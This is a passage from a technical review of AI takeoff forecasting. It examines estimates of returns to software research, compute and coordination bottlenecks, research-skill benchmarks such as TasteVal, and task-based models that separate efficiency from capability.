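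More careful methods fit λ and β separately. The equation has three unknown constants, so this takes measurements of A on at least four dates, and more if the data are noisy. In most areas of AI, researchers have only an average growth rate and must rely on prior assumptions for the rest. Erdil and colleagues report that even with better data, often no measure of research input fits significantly better than assuming research input has no effect.

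### Published estimates

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated r for language models and computer vision using the number of published papers as the measure of research input. Eth and Davidson drew on several fields to estimate a rough range for r. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts from one of the vision estimates and adjusts it. Tadepalli collects most of these values.

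| Source | Field | Central r | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 (90%) |
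| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software in recent years | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The two rows from Forethought rely heavily on the vision estimate of 1.4, so they aren't independent evidence. Ho and Whitfill's vision estimate uses the same kind of data and statistical method as the 1.4 estimate.

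Chess has the best record of software quality, because people can test each version of a program against the others. Erdil and colleagues used Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have updated it frequently since 2013. Chess also has the lowest central estimate of r in the table. This suggests that r isn't above 1 for all software, but it isn't strong evidence that r is low for AI, because chess programs differ a lot from language models.

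### What counts as software progress

Tadepalli uses a growth rate of 0.86 log points a year for research input, based on staff numbers at leading AI companies since late 2022. That is about 2.4-fold a year. For r to be above 1, software quality must therefore grow more than 2.4-fold a year, or double in less than about 10 months. Published rates of software progress fall on both sides of this line:

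| Measure of software quality | Growth per year | Log points per year | r if input grows by 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency including post-training (Anson Ho's best guess) | 10× | 2.30 | 2.68 |
| Inference efficiency at a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 3.2× | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training efficiency, pre-training only | 3× | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Training efficiency with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP (doubling in 13 months) | 1.9× | 0.64 | 0.74 |
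| Changes whose multiplier doesn't depend on scale | 1.1× | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Every row describes the same work by the same researchers. An analyst using the first row would predict a dramatic explosion, while one using the fourth would predict that progress slows down. The last row, which Tadepalli takes from the reconstruction by Gundlach's group, leaves out better data and any invention that helps more at larger scale, so it is too narrow to measure software progress as a whole.

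These ratios are only illustrations, because the figures behind them cover different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022. The inference rate covers April 2024 to November 2025, the fixed-compute rate covers 2017 to 2025, and the usual estimate of pre-training progress covers 2012 to 2023. If staff numbers grew more slowly before 2022, dividing a long-run rate of software progress by 0.86 makes r too low.

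The estimate depends at least as much on which staff are counted as on the period. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. With that growth rate as the input, even the fixed-compute measure gives an r of about 3.

### Compute growth that looks like research

Training runs have grown enormously over the period that the estimates cover. If a method's multiplier rises with scale, some of the apparent software progress comes from buying more chips. Suppose the multiplier is

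M = B × C^θ,

where C is training compute, B stands for the ideas researchers have found so far, and θ shows how strongly the multiplier depends on scale. Taking logarithms and looking at growth over time gives

growth of M = growth of B + θ × (growth of C).

Dividing by the growth of research input gives the r that an analyst would measure:

measured r = (growth of B) / (growth of E) + θ × (growth of C) / (growth of E).

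When the stock of hardware is fixed, C stops growing and the second term disappears. The measured r is therefore higher than the r that would apply in a software intelligence explosion whenever θ is positive and compute was growing during the measurement.

The company that kept one recipe and increased its training compute 4.2-fold each year shows how large the error can be. Its multiplier relative to an LSTM rose by 63% a year, which corresponds to a θ of 0.34. If its research staff had grown by 0.86 log points a year, an analyst would have measured an r of 0.57, but the true value was zero because its researchers had found nothing new.

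For a measured software gain of threefold a year, with compute growing 4.2-fold and research input growing by 0.86 log points, the correction is:

| θ | Rise in the multiplier per tenfold increase in compute | r with hardware fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.28 |
| 0.10 | 1.3× | 1.11 |
| 0.17 | 1.5× | 0.99 |
| 0.34 | 2.2× | 0.71 |

The experiments on mixture-of-experts models implied a θ of about 0.10, which leaves r above 1, but a θ of 0.17 would lower r to the threshold of 1. Nobody knows the right θ for all the methods in a modern model combined, and its value depends on the baseline.

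Measuring progress at a small fixed scale can also overcorrect. Suppose a new method has a multiplier of 1 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the multiplier grows by a factor of 1.3 with each tenfold increase in compute. Researchers measuring at 10¹⁸ FLOP would find no gain, though the method gives about an 8-fold gain at 10²⁶. A laboratory with a fixed but very large stock of chips could discover that method and get the whole gain, so the r of 0.74 in the fixed-compute row is probably too low for such a laboratory. Ideally, researchers would hold compute fixed at the scale of today's largest runs, but they would have to repeat runs of that size with old methods.

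### Gains that the measure misses or misprices

Software quality is a latent variable, which means researchers infer it from a model instead of observing it. Erdil and colleagues point to a similar problem in economics, where estimates of China's productivity growth from 1978 onwards range from about zero to 3.6% a year, depending largely on which output figures economists accept. For AI, several measurement choices bias estimates of r, the returns to software research, in predictable directions.

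Leaving out post-training makes r too low. Most estimates of training efficiency come from pre-training loss, but the denominator of r also counts researchers' work on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Eth and Davidson cite an informal Anthropic estimate that post-training improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as the 2.8-fold gain from better pre-training algorithms. If the two gains multiply, software grows by 2.13 log points a year instead of 1.03, and r rises from 1.2 to 2.5. Those figures date from 2024, before reinforcement learning became such a large part of training.

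Counting FLOP also makes estimates of r too low because it misses throughput gains. When OpenAI's kernel work cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, the same money could pay for 25% more AI workers. A gain of that size every year would add 0.22 log points to software growth and about 0.26 to r. Measures based on prices already include such gains, so adding them to an estimate from the inference row of the table would count them twice.

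The direction of the bias is less clear when analysts value greater capability only as extra workers. If each doubling of training efficiency is worth m doublings of research labour, the number to compare with 1 is m × r. When training efficiency grows threefold a year, m × r is 0.64 if m is 0.5 and 2.6 if m is 2.

Ho and Whitfill say the error could make estimates of r too low or too high. Extra intelligence might be so valuable for research that counting it as a few more workers makes r far too low. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so r might be lower if intelligence were used as the measure of output. They also point out that most models of an intelligence explosion assume AIs become more numerous, although an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably change little.

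Data that companies buy makes estimates of r too high. When a company pays outside doctors or programmers to write training examples, the resulting model improvements count as software progress, but the people who wrote the examples appear in neither the company's staff numbers nor a count of research papers. If bought data supplied a third of a threefold yearly gain, the remaining growth would be 0.73 log points and r would be 0.85 instead of 1.28. Automated researchers might replace the outside experts by generating and checking data themselves. The gains could then continue without the purchases, but the work would use some of the AI labour that the forecast has assigned to research.

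### What counts as research input

The measures of research input used in the denominator also miss relevant work. A count of papers on language processing leaves out useful ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer of a network, whose use in transformers was heavily inspired by work on computer vision. A count of OpenAI's employees leaves out academic research that the company uses.

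A narrow measure of research input usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. So if research outside the leading companies contributes a lot, counting only those companies' staff makes the estimate of r too low. But outsiders' inventions may be much less useful, since nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest models.

Headcounts also give every researcher equal weight. If a growing company has to hire less productive people, its real research input grows more slowly than its staff, which again makes the estimate of r too low. Paper counts may make the estimate too high if companies keep more of their work secret over time, because published research then grows more slowly than total research.

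AI labour is becoming too large a share of research input to leave out. Tadepalli's calculation treats research input as human labour because AI supplied only a small share of it during the period. But Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on its own, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August. An analyst who divides 2026's software progress by the growth in human staff will credit people with AI's work and overestimate r.

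The largest correction concerns experiment compute. Ho and Whitfill's second method for language models treats research input as a mixture of labour and compute at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by about 0.85 log points a year and spending on compute by about 1.3. They give compute a weight of about two thirds, which is their estimate of its share of research spending. Total input then grew by

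0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

log points a year. With software growing by 1.1, r is about 0.96.

That figure applies if compute keeps growing. If compute is fixed, better software increases only the labour part of research input, which has a weight of one third. Ho and Whitfill therefore say that all their estimates should be a third as large in that case, which puts every one below 1. The highest, 1.89 for language models, falls to 0.63. The r of about 1.4 in Chan and colleagues' worked example is an average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and the same cut would reduce it to less than 0.5. Progress in that example would then slow down instead of becoming ten times faster in 17 months.

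This reduction is only as reliable as the two-thirds weight on compute. Using a share of spending as the weight assumes that markets are competitive and that the balance between staff and chips is already optimal, which is a strong assumption for companies growing this quickly. If the true weight on compute were one third, the estimate for language models would fall only to about 1.26.

### How Forethought adjusts its estimates

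Eth and Davidson start from the estimates for individual fields and adjust them upward twice. Post-training and methods that let models think faster might raise r by up to a factor of two, and capability gains might plausibly double it again. Applying both adjustments in full to the vision estimate would give 5.6, which is above their range of 1 to 4. They stress the uncertainty, and they also think that holding hardware constant could reduce r significantly.

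Eth and Davidson's two adjustments may count some gains twice, a risk they partly acknowledge. They warn that a laboratory can use better training to make models cheaper to run or more capable, but can't get the full benefit of both. Fine-tuning mostly makes models more capable, so if the first factor of two includes its benefits, the second should cover only the gains that the first leaves out.

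Davidson and Houlden set out a longer chain of adjustments:

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | starting point | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI automates research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

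The final value of r is close to the starting value because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The upward adjustments multiply r by almost 3, and the downward ones reduce it by about 70%.

For the first factor of two, Davidson and Houlden add the benefit of a more capable model to the benefit of one that takes less compute to run. Both benefits come from the same gain in training efficiency, but adding them does not double count it. Training with twice as much physical compute would normally produce a model about 1.4 times larger, which takes 1.4 times as much compute to run. Their estimate of the benefit of greater capability is measured per unit of inference compute, so it already subtracts that increase. When the gain comes from a better method, the laboratory can get the same ability without the larger model, so they add half a doubling back. The weak part is the estimate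 of the capability benefit, which rests on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

Davidson and Houlden's reduction for experiment compute seems too small. Their growth model gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. If the two had grown equally fast in the past, stopping the growth of compute should halve r, but they reduce it by only a quarter. They argue that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies have not been able to run more of these experiments over time because the experiments have grown along with the training runs. If so, past progress depended less on growing compute than the equal weights suggest. Halving r at this step anyway, and keeping the later steps in proportion, gives a final value of about 0.8 instead of 1.2.

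The factor of 9/16 corrects for scale. Epoch AI found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months, while Hernandez and Brown, who kept performance fixed at AlexNet's level, found 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the whole difference to hardware growth, although the two studies also used different methods and covered different years. Forethought's later figures for language models happen to give almost the same ratio, with doublings every 7 months at the frontier and every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. The corrections for experiment compute and hardware scale could overlap, since both remove progress that came from having more chips, and in that case the chain of corrections removes too much.

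The last step assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, about ten tenfold improvements away. Three of those improvements would happen by 2030, so r would fall by three tenths. Nobody knows where the limits are, and Davidson and Houlden say that returns could fall much sooner or stay high until software has nearly reached them.

Their estimate for running costs alone, which avoids the speculative conversion of capability into workers, also starts from 1.4. They reduce it to about 1 because a gain in training efficiency may produce a smaller saving in inference. Adding techniques such as distillation, pruning and better caching raises the range to between 1 and 2. But this estimate leaves out the three downward steps in the main chain, which would reduce the range to about 0.3 to 0.6 if applied in full. The full reduction is probably too large, because some of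 the techniques need little experiment compute, but the estimate still offers little independent support for an r above 1.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that new experiments would be more useful than further statistical work. One proposal is to train models with controlled combinations of algorithms and text to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have since done this for small models and found that data mattered more than algorithms. Larger experiments could show how much of the measured progress a company would lose if it had to stop buying or collecting new data.

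Another proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve their algorithms. This would test the weight on experiment compute directly, instead of inferring it from company spending. Random assignment matters because companies normally give more compute to the people and projects they expect to succeed.

Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can make progress with small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips is less of an obstacle. Researchers could also use these runs to measure how the compute multiplier changes with scale, which would supply the missing θ. But testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much compute as one of the largest training runs, and only a few companies have that much.

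Those companies could improve the estimates without new experiments by reporting how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring such reports. With these figures, an analyst could measure all three inputs over the same period as the software progress they produced.

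## Inputs that more effective compute does not replace

When Ho and Whitfill lowered their estimates of r for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, they assumed that extra researchers can always partly make up for missing compute. Labour has a weight of one third in their formula, so a thousand times more researchers on the same chips produce ten times the research effort. But past some point, extra researchers might have no chips to test their ideas on and contribute almost nothing. Research also takes time and training data, and better software doesn't automatically supply either.

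### Substitutes and complements

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input replaces another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input puts a ceiling on output. The usual formula is

E = (γ × C^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here E is research effort, C is experiment compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes C^γ × L^(1−γ), the version Ho and Whitfill used.

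Suppose the two weights are equal and that C, L and E all start at 1. If compute stays at 1 while labour grows, research effort becomes:

| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

With 100 times the labour, a σ of 0.83 gives a research effort not very different from that with a σ of 1. With a million times the labour, research effort is about 40 times smaller with a σ of 0.83 than with a σ of 1. A laboratory could therefore speed up a great deal before it noticed a ceiling.

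Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this formula to AI research. Economists' estimates for other industries imply that progress could become at most roughly 2 to 100 times faster, and a well-known estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing implies a limit of about six times. But those estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula over a millionfold change.

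### Four laboratories, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of AI companies. They collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, which gave them 27 company-years. A company that keeps its costs down should shift towards whichever input is getting cheaper, and it should shift further if the inputs replace each other easily. In the formula, this means

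ln(C / L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute).

The slope of a line through the data therefore estimates σ, and it came out at 2.58. At that value, a company whose wages double relative to the price of compute will use six times as much compute per researcher, so compute and researchers look like good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced total experiment compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. They defined this number as

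N = x × (experiment compute) / (training compute),

where x allows for smaller tests. If a test a thousandth of the size of the final run is just as informative, x is 1,000. With N in place of C, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

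The two answers differ because the price of a FLOP fell, while the price of a frontier experiment rose relative to wages because training runs grew so fast. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If compute is priced by the FLOP, it was getting cheaper, which suggests that companies were using it in place of people. But frontier experiments were getting more expensive, and a company that spends a larger share of its money on something as its price rises probably can't do without it.

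| Data used | σ with total compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated another way | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it, so compute and labour are not reliably substitutes even in the optimistic version.

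The data on experiment compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Denain and Wu later reached a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, that only about a tenth of its research and development compute went to final runs. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor for every company and year, σ isn't affected, but it would be if the true ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that their frontier estimate in particular "could be badly wrong", because they in effect assumed that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

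They do argue against the version with total compute. If that version were correct, adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't have changed σ, but it changed σ drastically. The argument is less convincing than it sounds, because they calculated experiment compute from training compute.

The choice of version matters a lot for takeoff. If σ is above 1, software progress can accelerate without more chips whenever r, measured for labour alone, is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort hits its ceiling, and progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this condition implausible because it would also allow a fixed staff of human researchers to set off an explosion.

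### Why better algorithms may not help

Better algorithms reduce the compute a laboratory needs for each experiment, but they may not let it run more experiments. Suppose it has 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for experiments and 10²⁶ FLOP for its next final run, and it trusts only tests that use at least 1% as much compute as the final run. Each test then takes at least 10²⁴ FLOP, so the laboratory can run at most 300, whether or not its algorithms improve.

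If someone then finds a training method with a compute multiplier of ten, a test that reaches the old level of performance takes only 10²³ FLOP, and the laboratory could run 3,000 of them. But if the laboratory still uses 10²⁶ FLOP for the final run to get a better model, a test at 1% of that size still takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and the laboratory can run only 300. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the multiplier cancels out because it appears in both experiment compute and training compute.

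The new method therefore relieves the shortage of experiments only to the extent that the laboratory uses it to reduce the compute each model needs rather than to make models more capable, even though its compute multiplier is ten in both cases.

Small tests can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also hide a method's value. For example, training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time.

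Forethought doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is a good argument against a σ close to zero, but a weaker one against a σ of, say, 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and some of the measured progress came from scaling up old inventions.

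A laboratory could also rely on smaller tests, but they would have to keep shrinking relative to the final model. If a tenfold software gain goes into a better final model, the laboratory can run ten times as many tests only if each is a tenth as large relative to that model's effective compute and still gives reliable results. Scaling laws show that some extrapolation from small tests to large models is possible, and automated researchers might get better at it.

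Better research taste would also help, including the sense to stop a failing experiment early. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times, which would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 in the table without any extra chips or people. These are only eight guesses, but they point to a real gap in the economic estimates, which are based on the number of workers and not on how good they are.

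Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, so compute would slow an explosion only in its later stages. It puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, expects compute to be a strong constraint, but his estimate of about 15% for software progress of that size after AI research is automated still falls within Forethought's range.

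### Research skill measured in compute

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much experiment compute good judgement can save. They gave AI models eight unpublished research problems on subjects such as choosing pre-training data and fine-tuning. The models could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, wrote the code and ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked through the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline.

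In this test, a model's compute multiplier is the chip time the expert needed to reach a score divided by the chip time the model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

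This kind of skill makes experiments, the scarce input, more useful. With equal weights and a σ of 0.71, unlimited labour of the old quality can raise research effort at most 5.7-fold. If each experiment also becomes as useful as 2.3 of the old ones, the ceiling rises to 13-fold.

Some direct evidence also suggests that AI labour can replace experiment compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose 1.38-fold for 53% more total cost, though the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the test. The best models' errors were about halfway between the errors from guessing that the last score would repeat and the smallest errors that random variation allows.

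The 2.3 figure mostly measures how soon a model reaches a known score, not how far it can exceed that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore also compared final scores, regardless of the compute used. Relative to the experts, these scores have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of a recent speed-up. Models' speed at matching a good result has grown much faster than their ability to improve on it, so even a measure of research skill has to separate efficiency from capability.

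The test also leaves out much of what a frontier laboratory does. Forty hours on one chip at a quarter of its peak speed is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly three million times less than a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the test can't show whether a discovery would still work at scale. The experimenters had also already chosen the problems, and they gave the models a quick and reliable score after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant.

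None of the 540 classified final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, nor did any of the roughly 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the human experts didn't invent such a component either, so the problems may not have required one.

The 2.3 multiplier applies to experiments run one after another. A model with this multiplier reaches the expert's score in less than half the time on the same chip. Giving the expert 2.3 chips wouldn't have the same effect, because the expert could run more experiments at once but would still have to wait for each round of results before planning the next.

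### Waiting for results

Training a large model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In Eth and Davidson's example with an r of 3, software becomes infinitely good after 81 days. If every improvement required a 90-day training run, the first new model would still be unfinished on day 81.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what such delays do to the mathematics. The growth equation assumes that each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Ord instead divides progress into rounds and calls the time that round n takes the generation time, Tₙ. For software to grow without limit before some fixed date, two conditions must hold:

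- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time
- the gains from all the rounds add up without limit

Rounds of 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on meet the condition on time, since infinitely many fit into a year. Shrinking rounds don't always meet it. If round n takes 12/n months, the rounds last 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, and only finitely many fit before any date. Larger gains per round can't make up for failing the condition. If rounds have any minimum length above zero, only finitely many can finish by a given date, so software progress by then is finite however much each round adds.

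Growth could still be extremely fast. If each round doubles the quality of the software, and the rounds shorten from 12 months to 6 to 3 and then stay at 3, software quality goes from doubling once a year to growing 16-fold a year. Ord thinks a path like this is plausible, with a period of acceleration, then steady growth at a much higher rate, and finally a plateau.

A round can already take only seconds when an AI rewrites the program that gives it tools and instructions, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Chan and colleagues suggest that laboratories could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, or by using better methods to reach a given ability with less training. As with experiments, a laboratory that uses the whole gain to train a more capable model doesn't shorten training.

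### Work that can't be divided

Even with enough chips, a laboratory might not be able to give a million AI researchers useful work. In the growth equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are ten or ten billion. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring more engineers, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it.

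Trammell's model adds "parallelization technology", meaning everything that helps a laboratory divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can handle. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, a software gain that lets it run two million does not increase useful research effort.

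The effect of automation on progress depends on how fast coordination improves. If coordination keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than the technology they work on, progress still accelerates, but less quickly than those models predict. If it improves more slowly than the technology, automation may make progress permanently faster without continued acceleration.

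AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Nobody has measured how many agents can work on a problem before the extra ones start to duplicate the others' work. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time.

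### Running out of things to learn from

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028. Human demonstrations will also be less useful once AI systems are better than the people giving them. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around both problems by letting models attempt tasks and learn from the attempts that a computer marks as correct. AI research suits this approach fairly well, because an agent can change a training method and measure the result. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

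Effective compute could therefore grow enormously without improving AI across the board. Ord argues that even infinite effective compute might not produce a system that exceeds humans at everything. With today's methods, the system could still fail in fields where answers are hard to score or where the knowledge it needs was never written down.

Better data can also improve capabilities when chips are scarce. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. It also raises the possibility of an explosion driven by better practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

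### Which way a single multiplier errs

Suppose σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is 0.71, and the two inputs have equal weights. Two laboratories each make a software gain that a forecaster counts as ten times more research labour. The first laboratory only gets cheaper copies of its AI researchers, and its research effort rises 2.4-fold. In the second, the AI researchers also choose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, and research effort rises 4.3-fold. A forecaster who assumes that σ is 1 predicts a 3.2-fold rise for both, which is too high for the first laboratory and too low for the second.

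Limits on time and coordination mostly mean that the forecast pace of progress is too fast. Long training runs delay the benefits of a more capable model, and limits on coordination reduce the value of extra copies. AI progress could still accelerate despite these limits, and METR (2026), in a note on the economics of self-improving AI, does not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming. A shortage of data mainly means that a single multiplier overstates the range of things AI will be able to do, since the multiplier can keep rising on progress in mathematics and programming alone.

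## Takeoff models that separate efficiency from capability

A takeoff model that uses one number for software implies that enough copies of a weak AI model can replace a strong one. Tadepalli argues that this simplification is implausible for AI research, because it also implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

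The objection is most convincing for work that is hard to check. If a thousand students each propose a research direction, someone still has to recognise the best proposal. Making many attempts helps more when a computer can score them, as when DeepMind's small programming model beat a much larger one by making a million attempts at each problem.

Extra agents can stop helping even when scoring is easy. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the best agent that METR tested was more cost-effective than people only up to about $3,000 of spending. The technology news site The Decoder reports that human effort on the contest came to an estimated $250,000.

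### Research as a set of tasks

Tadepalli's alternative adapts a model of economic growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. AI research consists of many tasks, and people can do all of them. AI can do a share α, which Tadepalli calls capability. On those tasks, one unit of inference compute does the work of ν human researchers, and ν is efficiency. A laboratory with Z units of inference compute therefore has AI labour equivalent to

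X = ν × Z

human researchers. Tadepalli calls X "effective compute", although it comes from inference compute and the usual measure comes from training compute.

The tasks are complements, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. If the laboratory divides its L human researchers and its AI labour as well as possible, its research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

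This holds as long as each automated task gets at least as much labour as each human-only task. Otherwise people go back to helping with the automated tasks, and output is L + X.

Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61, from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. At that value, the formula gives these outputs for a laboratory whose people alone would produce 1:

| AI labour, as a multiple of human staff | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
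|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 210 | 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

Efficiency gains move a laboratory down a column. With half the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour raises output only about 5.9-fold, because people still have to do the other half. They can all move to those tasks, which doubles the labour on each one, and plentiful results from the automated tasks make up for some of the remaining shortage. The ceiling is

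L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

With a σ of 0.61, the outer exponent is 2.56. Halving the human-only share therefore multiplies the ceiling by 2^2.56, or 5.9, and cutting the share to a tenth of its value multiplies the ceiling by 10^2.56, or about 370. Economists call this kind of constraint a Baumol effect, in which slow activities limit overall progress even when others advance quickly.

The ceilings are very sensitive to σ. If extra work on one task couldn't make up for a shortage on another at all, σ would be 0 and the ceilings would be 2 and 10. At 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, they would be about 59 and 760,000. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research tasks, so Tadepalli borrows a value from models of the wider economy.

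Capability gains move a laboratory across a row. With AI labour equal to ten times the human staff, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% adds almost nothing to output. Output can't exceed the total labour available, which is 11 times the human staff, and the extra automation only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Efficiency gains act like population growth because they increase the amount of AI labour. Without them, the laboratory has a fixed workforce, and its progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

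### Why the slower condition governs

Tadepalli puts this research output into the same growth equation that the one-number models use. As the level of technology A rises, efficiency grows in proportion to A^η and the human-only share of tasks shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). These exponents give two separate returns to research:

efficiency returns: r_E = λη / β

capability returns: r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

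Here λ again measures how well researchers work in parallel, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time cumulative research doubles, AI labour doubles r_E times and the ceiling from human-only tasks doubles r_C times. A software intelligence explosion requires both r_E and r_C to be above 1.

Suppose r_E is 2 and r_C is 0.8. AI labour soon becomes so plentiful that output approaches the ceiling and can then grow only as fast as the ceiling does. Progress slows because doubling research less than doubles the ceiling. If the values are swapped, the ceiling rises far above output, but AI labour grows too slowly for output to catch up. In the long run, the smaller return determines whether progress accelerates.

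In this model, the human-only share of research shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so people always remain involved. An explosion can still happen if the share shrinks fast enough. Eth and Davidson's model applies only after AI has taken over all research, whereas Tadepalli's conditions depend on the speed of automation, which researchers can try to measure now.

### Time horizons as a measure of automation

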